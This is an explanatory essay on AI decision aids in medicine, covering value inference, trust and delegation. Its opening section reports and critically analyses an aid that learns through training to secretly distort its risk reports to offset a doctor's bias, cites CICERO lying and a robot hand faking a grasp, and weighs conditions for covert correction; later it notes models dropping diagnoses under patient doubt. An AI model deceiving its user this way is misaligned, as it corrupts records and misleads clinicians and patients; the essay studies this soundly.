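An aid can also make the opposite mistake and correct for its user's leanings without telling her. Swaminathan and Danks imagine an aid that learns to do this with a doctor who enjoys unusual surgery, because its reward depends on the team's results.

Suppose the aid rates each patient's need for surgery from 0 to 100, and the doctor adds 10 to every rating because she wants to operate. If a patient's true need is 60 and the aid reports 60, the doctor arrives at 70. If it reports 50, she arrives at 60. Training that penalizes the square of the error in her final rating gives the honest report a penalty of 100 and the false one a penalty of 0, so the aid learns to report 50 without anyone programming it to deceive her.

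Builders could have the aid learn the doctor's goals and pursue those instead. But Swaminathan and Danks point out that estimates of a person's values are nearly always incomplete and noisy, so the aid would probably still compensate somewhat. The closer its goals came to hers, the more it would also help her operate on people who don't need surgery.

The correction can also grow. The doctor notices that she operates less than she wants to, so she starts adding 20 points to the aid's reports. The aid learns to report 40. When she adds 30 instead, it learns to report 30. Her final judgment is 60 each time, but the report is now 30 points too low. If a colleague covers her shift and relies on the report without adjusting it, a patient who needs surgery may not get it. Swaminathan and Danks expect that the doctor will eventually find out, and may then ignore the aid or learn to manipulate it.

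The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. The paper cites a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball so that it seemed to be grasping it, and CICERO, an AI that lied to its allies in the board game Diplomacy. Both show that training can produce misleading behaviour, but neither system was compensating for a partner's bias. The paper also includes a game where deception is supposed to be part of the best strategy, but the solution requires one action to have a probability of 59/37. No probability can exceed 1, so the game doesn't support the paper's argument, though the surgery example doesn't depend on the game.

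### When secret correction might be acceptable

Swaminathan and Danks don't think that such corrections are always wrong. They hold that a developer may build them in if five conditions are met:

1. There is good evidence that the user's values harm certain people.
2. The developer can justifiably believe that a reasonable person in that group would consent if told in advance.
3. The shared goal matters much more morally than the user's own goal, and the team can realistically achieve it.
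4. The aid corrects no more than it has to.
5. The aid actively limits the harm that the correction does.

They add that nobody should deceive the user if there is another way to reach the moral goal.

The doctor who likes surgery may well meet the first three conditions. Unnecessary operations hurt patients, a reasonable patient would presumably want protection from them, and accurate diagnosis matters more than how interesting she finds her work. The last two are harder to meet, because the correction grows whenever she pushes back and can mislead anyone else who reads the report.

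The second condition has a gap when patients compete for treatment. If an aid secretly corrects a medic who puts the thief last, the thief would consent, because the medic's values harm him. The bystander might not, since he now has to wait, but the condition doesn't cover him. The five conditions also apply to corrections a developer chooses. If an aid instead learns to make a correction during training, it may be in use before anyone has considered whether the correction is justified.

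### What open disagreement would do instead

The doctor who underestimates heavy drinkers' chances of survival by 10 points shows how the two failures differ. Suppose a drinker's true chance is 25%, and the hospital continues life support when the chance is 20% or more. If the aid's forecast is higher than the doctor expects for a drinker, she subtracts 10 points from it.

| Aid | Its report | The doctor's forecast | Life support |
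|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her | 15% | 15% | Stops |
| Corrects her secretly | 35% | 25% | Continues |
| Disagrees openly | 25%, with a note that her forecasts for drinkers tend to be 10 points too low | 25% if the note persuades her, 15% if not | Depends on her |

The aid that agrees with her passes her error on to the patient and makes it harder to catch, because she seems to have a second opinion that confirms her own. The aid that secretly corrects her protects this patient but puts a false number in the record. She also never learns that she is wrong about drinkers, so she will make the same mistake whenever she works without the aid.

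Open disagreement can give a worse result for this patient, because the clinician may ignore the note. But she can also answer it. She may know something about the patient that the aid doesn't, and a secret correction would have cancelled out that knowledge. Or she may accept the 25% figure and still want to stop treatment, and then her colleagues can see that the disagreement is about values.

In the phone permissions experiment by Groschupp and colleagues, users sided with the model in about half of the disagreements after reading its reasons, though some may have done so only because the reasons sounded plausible. Swaminathan and Danks warn that other ways of reducing people's biases have proved ineffective in many fields. Their warning is a reason to measure how often open disagreement works before resorting to deception.

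Showing a model both opinions also seems to help it. GPT-5-mini's final accuracy was 59% when Fang and colleagues named only the wrong diagnosis, and 83% when they named both the wrong and the right one without saying how many clinicians supported each. Part of that gain comes from giving the model the right answer, which a real doctor couldn't do. But an aid could record its own diagnosis before seeing the doctor's, and then consider both.

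The aid would also have to hold its position. Most of the models that Manoranjan and colleagues tested often dropped their leading diagnosis when a patient expressed doubt without giving a reason. If an aid does the same with a doctor, it will stop disagreeing with her as soon as she objects.

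## Can a person's values be told apart from their errors?

A decision aid can disagree with its user's mistakes only if its builder can tell those mistakes from the user's values. When Kohane used his own triage choices as the standard for three chatbots, he noted that a doctor's choices reflect the doctor's values but may also reflect personal biases, conscious or unconscious. Studying more choices, or studying them more closely, doesn't always separate the values from the biases.

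Suppose a doctor decides whether to treat patients for a disease they may or may not have. Treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who needs it and does harm H to one who doesn't. If p is the chance that a patient has the disease, treatment is worthwhile when

p × B ≥ (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p ≥ H / (B + H)

Dr Moss and Dr Reed both start treating when a patient's true risk reaches 20%. Moss judges risk correctly, and thinks the harm of treating someone needlessly is a quarter of the benefit of treating someone who needs it. Reed thinks the harm is a ninth of the benefit, but she judges every risk to be half its true size.

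| | True risk at which she starts treating | Risk she sees at that point | Her H/B | Threshold she would want with accurate risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Moss | 20% | 20% | 1/4 | 20% |
| Dr Reed | 20% | 10% | 1/9 | 10% |

Moss and Reed have identical records, but an aid that measures risk accurately should treat their patients differently. Take 100 patients with a true risk of 15%, of whom 15 need treatment and 85 don't. If H is 1, Moss values the benefit at 4, so treating them all is worth 60 − 85 = −25 to her. Reed values the benefit at 9, so treating them all is worth 135 − 85 = +50 to her. An aid that copied the 20% threshold from Reed's record would withhold treatment that she would want to give.

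### Why more observation doesn't help

The problem is general, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person in two parts. Her reward function is what she wants. Her planner is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her skills, false beliefs and biases. An observer sees only what the two produce together:

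planner(reward function) = behaviour

This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and trying to work out what they are.

Moss's behaviour doesn't rule out any goal, even that she wants her patients to suffer. This is because any goal can be paired with a hypothetical planner that ignores goals and always produces the decisions she makes, and together they reproduce her record exactly. The argument holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.

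The obvious objection is that such a planner is absurd, and that we should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write the explanation out. By that measure, three absurd explanations of Moss's record are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing, and just happens to act this way.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake.
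- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and fails every time.

Each of these explanations is only a little longer than a description of her behaviour. Any other explanation also has to contain enough information to produce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. A realistic one is probably longer, because it has to specify which biases she has and how strong they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer but don't prove it, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. Reversing both the goals and the planner in any realistic explanation also gives another explanation that is about as simple and fits her behaviour equally well.

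Moss's record doesn't rule out the possibility that she tries to hurt her patients and fails every time. Nobody would believe that explanation, because people already hold assumptions about what humans want and how they fail, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

After ruling out the absurd explanations, a builder still has to choose between two believable ones, Moss and Reed. Moss is simpler, because describing an error takes extra words. But a builder who always chose the simpler explanation would never find a bias in any doctor.

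### Assuming which errors are common

One way to separate values from errors is to make some assumptions about how people go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a program that allows for false beliefs and for temptation. To model temptation, the program reduces a reward that is d steps away to 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k varies from person to person.

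Suppose k is 1, and Alice values a vegetarian café at 10 and a donut shop at 6. When the café is five steps away and the donut shop three, they are worth 1.7 and 1.5 to her, so she sets off for the café. Her route takes her past the donut shop. At its door, the shop is worth 6 to her and the café, now two steps away, is worth only 3.3, so she goes into the shop.

Evans and colleagues gave the program three trips in which someone ended up at the donut shop twice and at the café once. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that she preferred the café, not much above even odds, whereas a version that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred donuts. People reason in a similar way. When 120 participants explained a walk like Alice's after seeing earlier signs that she liked the café, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

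This method works only if the list of errors includes the one the person made. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A program that accounts only for temptation might infer that he enjoys writing late into the night, and delete his draft so that he can write it again.

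Adding the right error to the list may not be enough either. If the program allows for doctors who halve every risk, Moss's explanation and Reed's predict the record equally well, so a programmer who starts out 70% confident that the doctor judges risk correctly will still be 70% confident after a thousand cases.

Errors can occasionally make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a rational person who avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so an observer can't infer her preference from her path. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better. But an observer can infer her preference from this only if he already knows that she is over-optimistic.

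### Learning a person's errors where her goal is clear

Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's errors instead of assuming them. Her failures on tasks where her goal is obvious show how she goes wrong, and a program can allow for the same errors elsewhere. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player who is serving and presumably wants to win the game. Because her goal is clear, researchers can use her choices to estimate her beliefs.

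A builder could ask the two doctors how likely each patient is to have the disease, without asking them to decide on treatment. In a group where one in five patients turns out to have the disease, Moss will have said 20% and Reed 10%.

This assumes that a doctor makes the same errors in both settings. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Reed might forecast carefully in a quiz but halve the risks on a busy ward, or the reverse. The assumption also fails for a junior doctor whose judgment is still improving. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied people who are still learning to act well. They proved that an observer can reliably infer these people's preferences in some settings, but that no such guarantee is possible in others.

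Shah and colleagues tested their idea on simulated people who moved around a grid to reach rewards. A program watched each person, inferred what they wanted and planned for that goal. The table shows the average share of the available reward that the program obtained across 12 kinds of simulated people.

| What the program assumed | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67% |
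| The person makes random mistakes | 80% |
| Goals are known in some tasks, so it can learn the errors | 90% |
| No goals are known, but the person is close to rational | 86% |
| Neither | 3% |

In the last row, the program had no assumption about goals or rationality and learned almost nothing useful, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

The neural network that learned the errors brought gains, but it also planned imperfectly. With perfectly rational simulated people, an exact calculation obtained 98% of the reward and the learning program 87%. The program was also given 7,000 examples with known goals for every 1,000 without, far more than any doctor could provide.

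### Changing the stakes

A builder could also change the situation and watch how the doctor responds. Suppose a new drug does four times as much harm to patients who don't need it. Moss's H/B rises from 1/4 to 1, so she now treats at a risk of 50% or more. Reed's rises from 1/9 to 4/9, so she treats when the risk she sees is at least 31%, which is a true risk of 62%. Their records now differ for patients whose true risk is between 50% and 62%.

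But this depends on the exact form of Reed's error. Suppose she divides the true odds by 2.25 instead of halving the risk. A true risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, which she sees as 1 to 9, or 10%. So with the old drug she again starts treating at 20%. With the new one she waits until the odds she sees reach 4 to 9, when the true odds are 1 to 1, a risk of 50%. This is the same as for Moss. Whatever the drug's harms and benefits, these two doctors will always make the same choices.

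*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reaches a similar result for people who use AI systems. If a bias is fixed, it may never be possible to tell biased users from unbiased ones by their actions alone. Experiments can reveal a bias that depends on what the user currently believes, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for one's existing view. One method is a block of trials in which no choice earns a reward.

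### Checking forecasts against outcomes

Outcomes helped to separate skill from preference in the study of radiologists. But outcomes alone would show only that Moss and Reed both start treating at a true risk of 20%. The builder also needs to know what each doctor thought the risk was, so each doctor has to write down a forecast before deciding whether to treat.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes requires assumptions too. The forecast has to be the one Reed acted on, not a number she made up afterwards to fit her decision. Someone also has to find out who had the disease, which is difficult when patients are treated, because one who recovers may never have been ill. If the builder can deal with both problems, he can see from the data that Reed's forecasts are half the actual risks. If she also follows the threshold formula, he can work out that her H/B is 1/9. He still can't tell from the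 forecasts and outcomes whether 1/9 is the right ratio.

### Is there a stable value to find?

These methods all assume that the doctor has a fixed ratio in mind. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) found that real people are less steady. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, they asked members of the public which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies has usable answers from 52 people, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, and six of the cases appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order each time.

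In one hard case, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. The second would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited two years longer and would be able to work more. About 63% of the answers favoured the first patient. Across the three hard cases, people departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time, compared with 1% or less in the three easy ones. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer.

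People took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, so haste doesn't seem to be the main reason their answers varied. They also changed their minds more often when the two patients were nearly equal by their own priorities. Much of the variation could therefore come from people with stable values who face a near tie, where a small distraction can change their choice.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs of patients. Models of different people, each fitted to all of a person's sessions, agreed on 78%. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person arises because a model fitted to one session is rough. When the researchers simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, models of different sessions still agreed only 89% of the time. The percentages therefore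 don't show that people differ from themselves almost as much as they differ from others.

In a larger experiment, some people's priorities did seem to shift. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated cases 6–20% of the time. The 196 people with the steadier answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Another 153 often changed their answers and kept shifting the weight they gave each feature. Models trained on one person's answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group.

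The people who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired. If so, an aid should follow the answers they gave earlier, when they were still considering everything. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow their later answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from a person's choices alone which explanation is true. The builder faces the same problem as with Moss and Reed, except that the two explanations now concern one person at different times.

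Interviews can reveal some of what can't be seen from people's choices alone. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to explain their decisions about kidneys. Half of them used cut-offs or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't express. Some ignored features to make the decision easier, and some awarded points. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments.

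A cut-off can make a value look like an error. Suppose someone ignores alcohol up to three drinks a day but counts it heavily above that. A formula that gives every drink the same weight will predict her choices badly, and the aid's builder may blame her carelessness for the wrong predictions. Transplant doctors may also be more consistent than the people in these studies, who were mostly judging such cases for the first time.

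### What she would decide if informed and unbiased

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg don't expect people's raw choices to be reliable. Their proposed aid for a surgeon who gets a call at 3 a.m. would predict what he would decide if he were informed, rational and unbiased. They take the idea partly from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

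To measure the effect of ignorance, they suggest giving people different amounts of information and seeing whether their decisions change. This could tell Moss and Reed apart. If both are told that a patient's risk is 15%, and believe it, Moss will withhold treatment and Reed will give it.

The same test could help with cancer patients who volunteer for early drug trials. Many of them greatly overestimate their chance of benefiting. Some might still volunteer if they knew the real odds, because any chance is worth it to them, while others might withdraw.

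The test fails if the person doesn't take in the information. If Reed halves every figure she hears, she will treat a reported 15% as 7.5% and withhold treatment, as Moss does. A changed decision can also be hard to interpret. Phone users who reversed their choices after reading a model's reasons may have noticed a mistake, or the model may simply have persuaded them.

Confusion is harder to detect than ignorance. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest looking for it by describing patients with three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the extra detail may have confused them. But one feature can legitimately change the importance of another. For example, having five children may count in a patient's favour unless a court has convicted the patient of child abuse. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that it may not be easy to tell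 such legitimate changes from confusion.

### Who decides what counts as a bias?

To identify bias, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg survey people about which features should affect who gets a kidney. In their early results, the great majority ruled out race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, politics, wealth and dependence on state benefits. The aid's model of the surgeon would leave these features out. Its builders would also look for indirect effects, for example through postcodes, by checking whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney.

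If a doctor gives priority to patients of one sex because she believes their health matters more, this correction replaces her value with the majority's. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they want to help people apply their own standards, not impose standards that people might reject. Using the survey to correct her would impose such a standard, though I think the correction is still justified.

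A survey also gives no clear answer where the public is divided. Respondents disagreed about whether a criminal record, mental health or the number of dependents should matter, so a medic couldn't learn from the results whether to hold the thief's crime against him. The answers also depend on who takes part. Where most people think religion should count, the same procedure would produce an aid that counts it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that another sample might answer differently, and that no survey can show which features really should matter.

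The alternative is to let each doctor decide which of her tendencies are biases. Any prejudice she sincerely endorses then counts as a value. Her judgment may also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their values.

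Lindblom and Gustavsson (2026), in *Computer programs for moral advice*, think that builders of decision aids should collect people's reasons instead of their preferences. If a doctor says she favours one sex because those patients are sicker, a colleague can check whether they are. If she says their health matters more, the colleague knows the dispute is a moral one. Lindblom and Gustavsson also warn against confusing a prediction with a judgment, since an aid might correctly predict what a well-rested surgeon would say even if the surgeon is wrong.

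### Which standards are factual and which are moral

To separate values from errors, a builder needs a standard from outside the person's choices. Some of these standards are factual and others are moral.

| Question | What could answer it | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Does she underestimate risk? | Her forecasts and what happened to the patients | Factual |
| Would accurate figures change her decision? | Giving her figures that she believes | Factual |
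| Was she tired when she changed her answer? | Repeating the case when she is rested | Factual |
| Should an aid follow her earlier or her later view? | An argument about which view has more authority | Moral |
| May a patient's sex or criminal record count? | Moral argument, law or professional rules | Moral |
| How bad is needless treatment compared with a missed case? | Moral argument, including what patients want | Moral |

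Even a factual correction depends on a modest moral assumption. Outcomes can show that Reed estimates risks at half their true size, but the aid should use the true risks only if her decisions ought to rest on the truth. Almost every doctor would accept this assumption, and a patient would have good reason to insist on it.

How a doctor weighs harm against benefit is a value judgment. Suppose a third doctor forecasts perfectly but thinks that needless treatment is four times as bad as needed treatment is good. She would leave a patient with a 75% risk untreated, since her threshold is 80%. An aid has no forecasting error to correct here, so anyone who wants to overrule her has to argue that she is wrong about what matters.

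## Do people trust an aid that shares their values, and should they?

The In the Moment program fits decision aids to individual medics because it expects medics to trust such aids more and delegate more decisions to them. McVay and colleagues tested this with 64 military medical staff in Virginia and Hawaii. Each participant answered the triage dilemmas used to measure a medic's attributes. The researchers then picked the target profiles closest to and furthest from the participant's own, and configured one AI to match each. Participants reviewed decisions by these two AIs and by a baseline AI fitted to nobody, and rated their trust in each.

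Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the match covered one attribute and 0.23 when it covered several, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. If both measures follow a bell curve and we pick two ratings at random, the better-aligned AI will be the more trusted one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

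The participants also had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, and they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This is compatible with a correlation of only 0.22, because the correlation mixes ratings from people who trust almost any AI with ratings from people who trust hardly any. In the choice, each person compared the two AIs directly, so a slight preference was enough to decide it. A medic who trusts neither AI much, rating one 2.2 out of 5 and the other 2.0, will still pick the first every time.

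She also couldn't turn both down, so the 85% shows which AI the participants would rather delegate to if they had to, but not how many would delegate at all. The researchers also didn't measure what would have happened to patients. That would have been difficult, because the program picks dilemmas with several defensible answers. We can use such dilemmas to test whether medics trust the AI that decides as they do, but not whether they trust the one that is right.

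The comparison with the baseline may also make personalization look better than it is. McVay and colleagues report that the gap in alignment between the aligned AI and the baseline was larger than the variation among participants, so a medic might find it much harder to tell an aid fitted to her from one fitted to a colleague than from the baseline. They don't report whether medics could tell the two fitted aids apart, which a unit would want to know when deciding whether each medic needs her own.

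A 2025 journal article from the same program, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, also finds that alignment predicts both trust and delegation. Kitware says the program's first phase increased both. The effect is in the right direction, but it is so small that it gives little support to the second phase's aim of delegating decisions with no human in the loop.

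Even small changes in trust could matter, though, if people act on them. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) compared people's trust on each task with their own average. When a person's trust was one point higher, the odds that they said they would choose a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher, which would raise a 10% chance to about 62%. People were also more willing to delegate when they saw a graph, even after controlling for trust, and there was no clear sign that the graph helped them match their delegation to their trust.

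### Shared values or plain agreement

In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot for the program with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Each participant chose which of two casualties to treat, then saw which one a simulated decision-maker had chosen in a nearly identical case. For example, both cases might include a child whose quality of life would improve with treatment, but the child's sex and injury would differ. The decision-maker made either the same choice as the participant or the opposite one.

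Agreement and trust correlated at 0.22 among the 45 people recruited through Amazon's MTurk and at 0.15 among the 218 from Reddit. In the main analysis, agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The pilot also varied whether the AI explained itself. Explanations may have mattered more when the AI disagreed with the participant, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Compared with offering an explanation behind a button, giving none made the odds of a higher rating 36% lower when the AI disagreed with the participant and 10% lower when it agreed. These figures don't support Smith and colleagues' conclusion that explanations help most when a person already agrees with the AI.

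In this pilot, alignment meant one matching choice, which can come from a shared value, a shared false belief or luck. People trusted a decision-maker somewhat more if that decision-maker had made the same choice they did.

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tried to vary the values themselves. They used a questionnaire to find how each of 89 people ranked ten general values, such as security and self-direction. Each person then got advice from five chatbots on how to rescue a hostage from a building. One chatbot promoted the person's top two values, the next promoted the third and fourth, and so on.

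The plan failed because people felt more similar to the chatbot built on their third and fourth values than to the one built on their top two. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire was too general. Someone may value self-direction in general but care more about security when a kidnapper is in the building. A builder who asks a medic about her general values could likewise design her aid around values that hardly matter in triage.

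People did trust the chatbots they themselves rated as similar. The correlation between rated similarity and trust was 0.46, and when choosing a chatbot to take into the building, more than 72% of participants picked the one they had ranked highest on both. But participants might have rated a chatbot highly on both simply because they liked its advice. The military experiment is better evidence that similarity causes trust, because the researchers controlled how closely each AI matched the participant, though the correlation they found was only half as large.

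### Which aid changes more minds

People may say they trust an aid and then ignore it, so some researchers look at whether its advice changes decisions. Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, gave people dilemmas about who should get a kidney. Participants got no advice, advice from an AI with similar values, or advice from an AI with different values. When a person and the AI disagreed, the person was more likely to defer to the similar AI, yet the AI with different values had the larger overall effect on decisions. These effects depended on the values that the AI's recommendations displayed, not on whether people thought of it as similar.

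The two findings fit together because an aid can change a decision only when it disagrees, and one similar to its user seldom does. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi measured this in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, using questions of fact. People guessed whether someone in a photo was over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see a partner again. They then saw an aid's answer and could change their own.

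The researchers had first asked 305 people the same questions to find out which ones were hard. They then made aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Human-like aids went wrong on the questions most people get wrong, complementary aids went wrong only on questions most people get right, and others went wrong at random. A further 596 people used the aids.

| | Human-like aid | Complementary aid |
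|---|---|---|
| The aid disagreed with the person's first answer | 26% of decisions | 57% of decisions |
| The person then switched to the aid's answer | 43% of disagreements | 26% of disagreements |
| Share of all decisions that switched to the aid's answer | 11% | 15% |

People also rated the human-like aids as more useful, more predictable and about 6 percentage points more accurate, although the researchers had made the aids equally accurate.

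This misplaced trust led to mistakes. People who had the right answer switched to the human-like aid's wrong one an estimated 34% of the time, compared with 12% for the complementary aid. People also accepted more good advice from the human-like aid, 47% against 36%. The gap was larger for bad advice, probably because the human-like aid made its mistakes on hard questions, where people couldn't tell that it was wrong, while the complementary aid's mistakes were obvious. Overall, people's accuracy improved slightly more with the complementary aid, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

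No real aid would make mistakes only on easy questions, so the contrast is exaggerated. These aids also copied the mistakes of people in general. An aid fitted to one doctor would copy her own mistakes, which she might find even harder to spot.

In the kidney study, by contrast, there was often no right answer for people to move towards. If an aid with different values changes more of a surgeon's decisions, the surgeon acts more often on someone else's priorities. Whether that is good depends on whose priorities are better, which can't be judged by accuracy.

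### When agreement is a good reason for trust

Professionals also prefer advice that confirms what they already think. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, showed a mock triage system to mental health professionals and psychology students. Participants were more inclined to trust and accept its recommendations when they matched their first diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical when the system disagreed with them.

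Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, but some of it may be sensible. Imagine a doctor who gets 80% of her yes-or-no diagnoses right and has a new aid that is either good (right 90% of the time) or poor (60%). If its errors are independent of hers, a good aid will agree with her in 74% of cases and a poor one in 56%. If she starts out thinking the aid is equally likely to be good or poor, one agreement raises the chance that it is good to 57%, and one disagreement lowers it to 37%. A doctor who knows her own record is therefore right to treat each agreement or disagreement as weak evidence of the aid's quality.

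When an aid is fitted to a doctor's past diagnoses, its agreement with her is almost no evidence that it is accurate, because it was built to agree. Its agreement is also weaker evidence about the patient. Suppose she and an independent aid are each right 80% of the time. They are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, their answer is right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). An aid that copies her perfectly always agrees with her, and their answer is still right only 80% of the time. She will be far too confident if she mistakes the copy for an independent colleague, or if her aid changes its answer to match hers as soon as she states her view.

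### What a second opinion is worth

For forecasts, we can work out how much a doctor loses when an aid shares her errors. Say a doctor and an aid each estimate a patient's chance of survival, and each has an error variance of 100, which means a typical error of 10 percentage points. She takes the average of the two estimates. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

variance of the average = (100 + 100 + 2 × ρ × 100) / 4 = 50(1 + ρ)

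| Correlation between the errors (ρ) | Variance of the average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 0.4 | 70 | 8.4 points |
| 0.8 | 90 | 9.5 points |
| 1 | 100 | 10 points |

Averaging in an independent second opinion halves the variance of the doctor's error. If the aid's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the doctor's, averaging removes only a tenth of the variance, and the doctor's typical error falls by half a point. The formula also assumes that the errors average out to zero. If the doctor and the aid share a bias, averaging can't remove it.

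A copy of the doctor does have one advantage, which is that it leaves out her occasion noise. Take the doctor whose forecasts were 4 points too low on average, with a stable pattern of 6 points and daily swings of 8. Her average squared error was 116. If she averages her forecast with that of a perfect model of herself, her daily swings shrink by half and everything else stays:

4² + 6² + 4² = 16 + 36 + 16 = 68

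Now let her use a perfect model of a colleague instead, who is just as pessimistic overall and has an equally large but unrelated pattern. Her swings again shrink by half, and the two patterns partly cancel, so the 36 becomes 18 and the total is 50. The colleague's model is no more accurate than her own model, since each has a squared error of 52. It is worth more to her because it makes different mistakes. (Her own model's 52 is also lower than 68, so if that model is all she has, she would do better to adopt its forecast than to average it with hers.)

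None of this applies to differences in values. If one medic gives a patient's merit a weight of 0.6 and another gives it 0.2, the average of 0.4 is a third set of priorities that neither of them holds, not a better estimate of some true figure. A medic who wants an aid to express her values has no reason to average them with a colleague's.

Another, broader argument against customized AI in medicine is that it narrows what a doctor sees. An aid adapted to her preferences may leave out information that conflicts with them, and that may be the information she most needs. On this view, builders should be very cautious about customizing an aid wherever an impartial decision depends on a wide range of perspectives. The worry is realistic, given the models that mentioned fewer useful options once they had a user's profile.

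But a shared aid can reduce diversity too. If every doctor in a hospital relies on the same one, they may all start to make its mistakes, which would make a colleague's second opinion less useful. Personal aids would at least keep the doctors different from one another. This suggests that a doctor with a personal aid should get her second opinion on the facts from a colleague or a model not fitted to her.

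### When an aid with different values is the better choice

People often delegate to someone whose values differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges fees they would rather not pay. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when it makes sense to delegate to an AI whose values differ from the user's. It considers how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how close its values are to the user's, and its reach (the options and problems open to it).

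To hand every possible decision to an AI, a person must trust it to an extreme degree. Even if it shares her values, whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, she must come to expect that too. If its values might differ from hers, she must agree with its preference between any two options once she knows what it believes and wants. Hardly any aid could meet this standard, even one fitted to her very carefully.

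An aid for one type of decision only has to do better on average, by its user's values, than the user would alone. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a box that is equally likely to contain a payoff of −5, 3 or 8. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening is worth 2 on average, so she always opens it. Bob knows more, because he can rule out one payoff that the box doesn't contain. But his values differ from Alice's. Half the time he treats every payoff as 4 higher than it is to her, and half the time as 3 lower.

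If Bob shared Alice's values, his decisions would bring her 2.33 on average, so his extra knowledge is worth 0.33 to her. With the values he has, they bring her 1.92. His misalignment costs her 0.42, slightly more than his knowledge is worth, and she should decide for herself. (Herrmann and colleagues use a different score and leave two of Bob's successes out of their total, but they reach the same verdict.)

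Another example from Herrmann and colleagues doesn't work as they present it. The box now contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Alice would leave it shut. Bob can again rule out one value, but he has a different attitude to risk and charges $50. They conclude that Alice should hire him, but his decisions bring her only about $23 on average before the fee, so she would lose money. Their general point still holds, because she would gain by hiring him for less than $23, despite his different values.

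The same trade-off applies to treatment decisions. Suppose 20 of 100 patients need a treatment, and a doctor counts each needed treatment as +4 and each needless one as −1. She can use an aid that decides as she does or one that is warier of needless treatment.

| Aid | Needed treatments | Needless treatments | Worth by her values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of her | 14 | 16 | 56 − 16 = 40 |
| A warier aid that is much more accurate | 16 | 4 | 64 − 4 = 60 |
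| A warier aid that is about as accurate as she is | 9 | 4 | 36 − 4 = 32 |

By her own standards, the doctor should prefer the much more accurate aid, even though it doesn't share her values. She should prefer the copy only if the other aid is little more accurate than she is. When the facts are clear and only the priorities are in dispute, as with the thief and the bystander, extra accuracy doesn't help, and only a closer match in values does. Personalization is therefore most useful to an operator in cases like those the In the Moment program selects. For chest X-rays, where differences in skill matter more than differences in preference, she would usually do better with the most accurate aid she can find.

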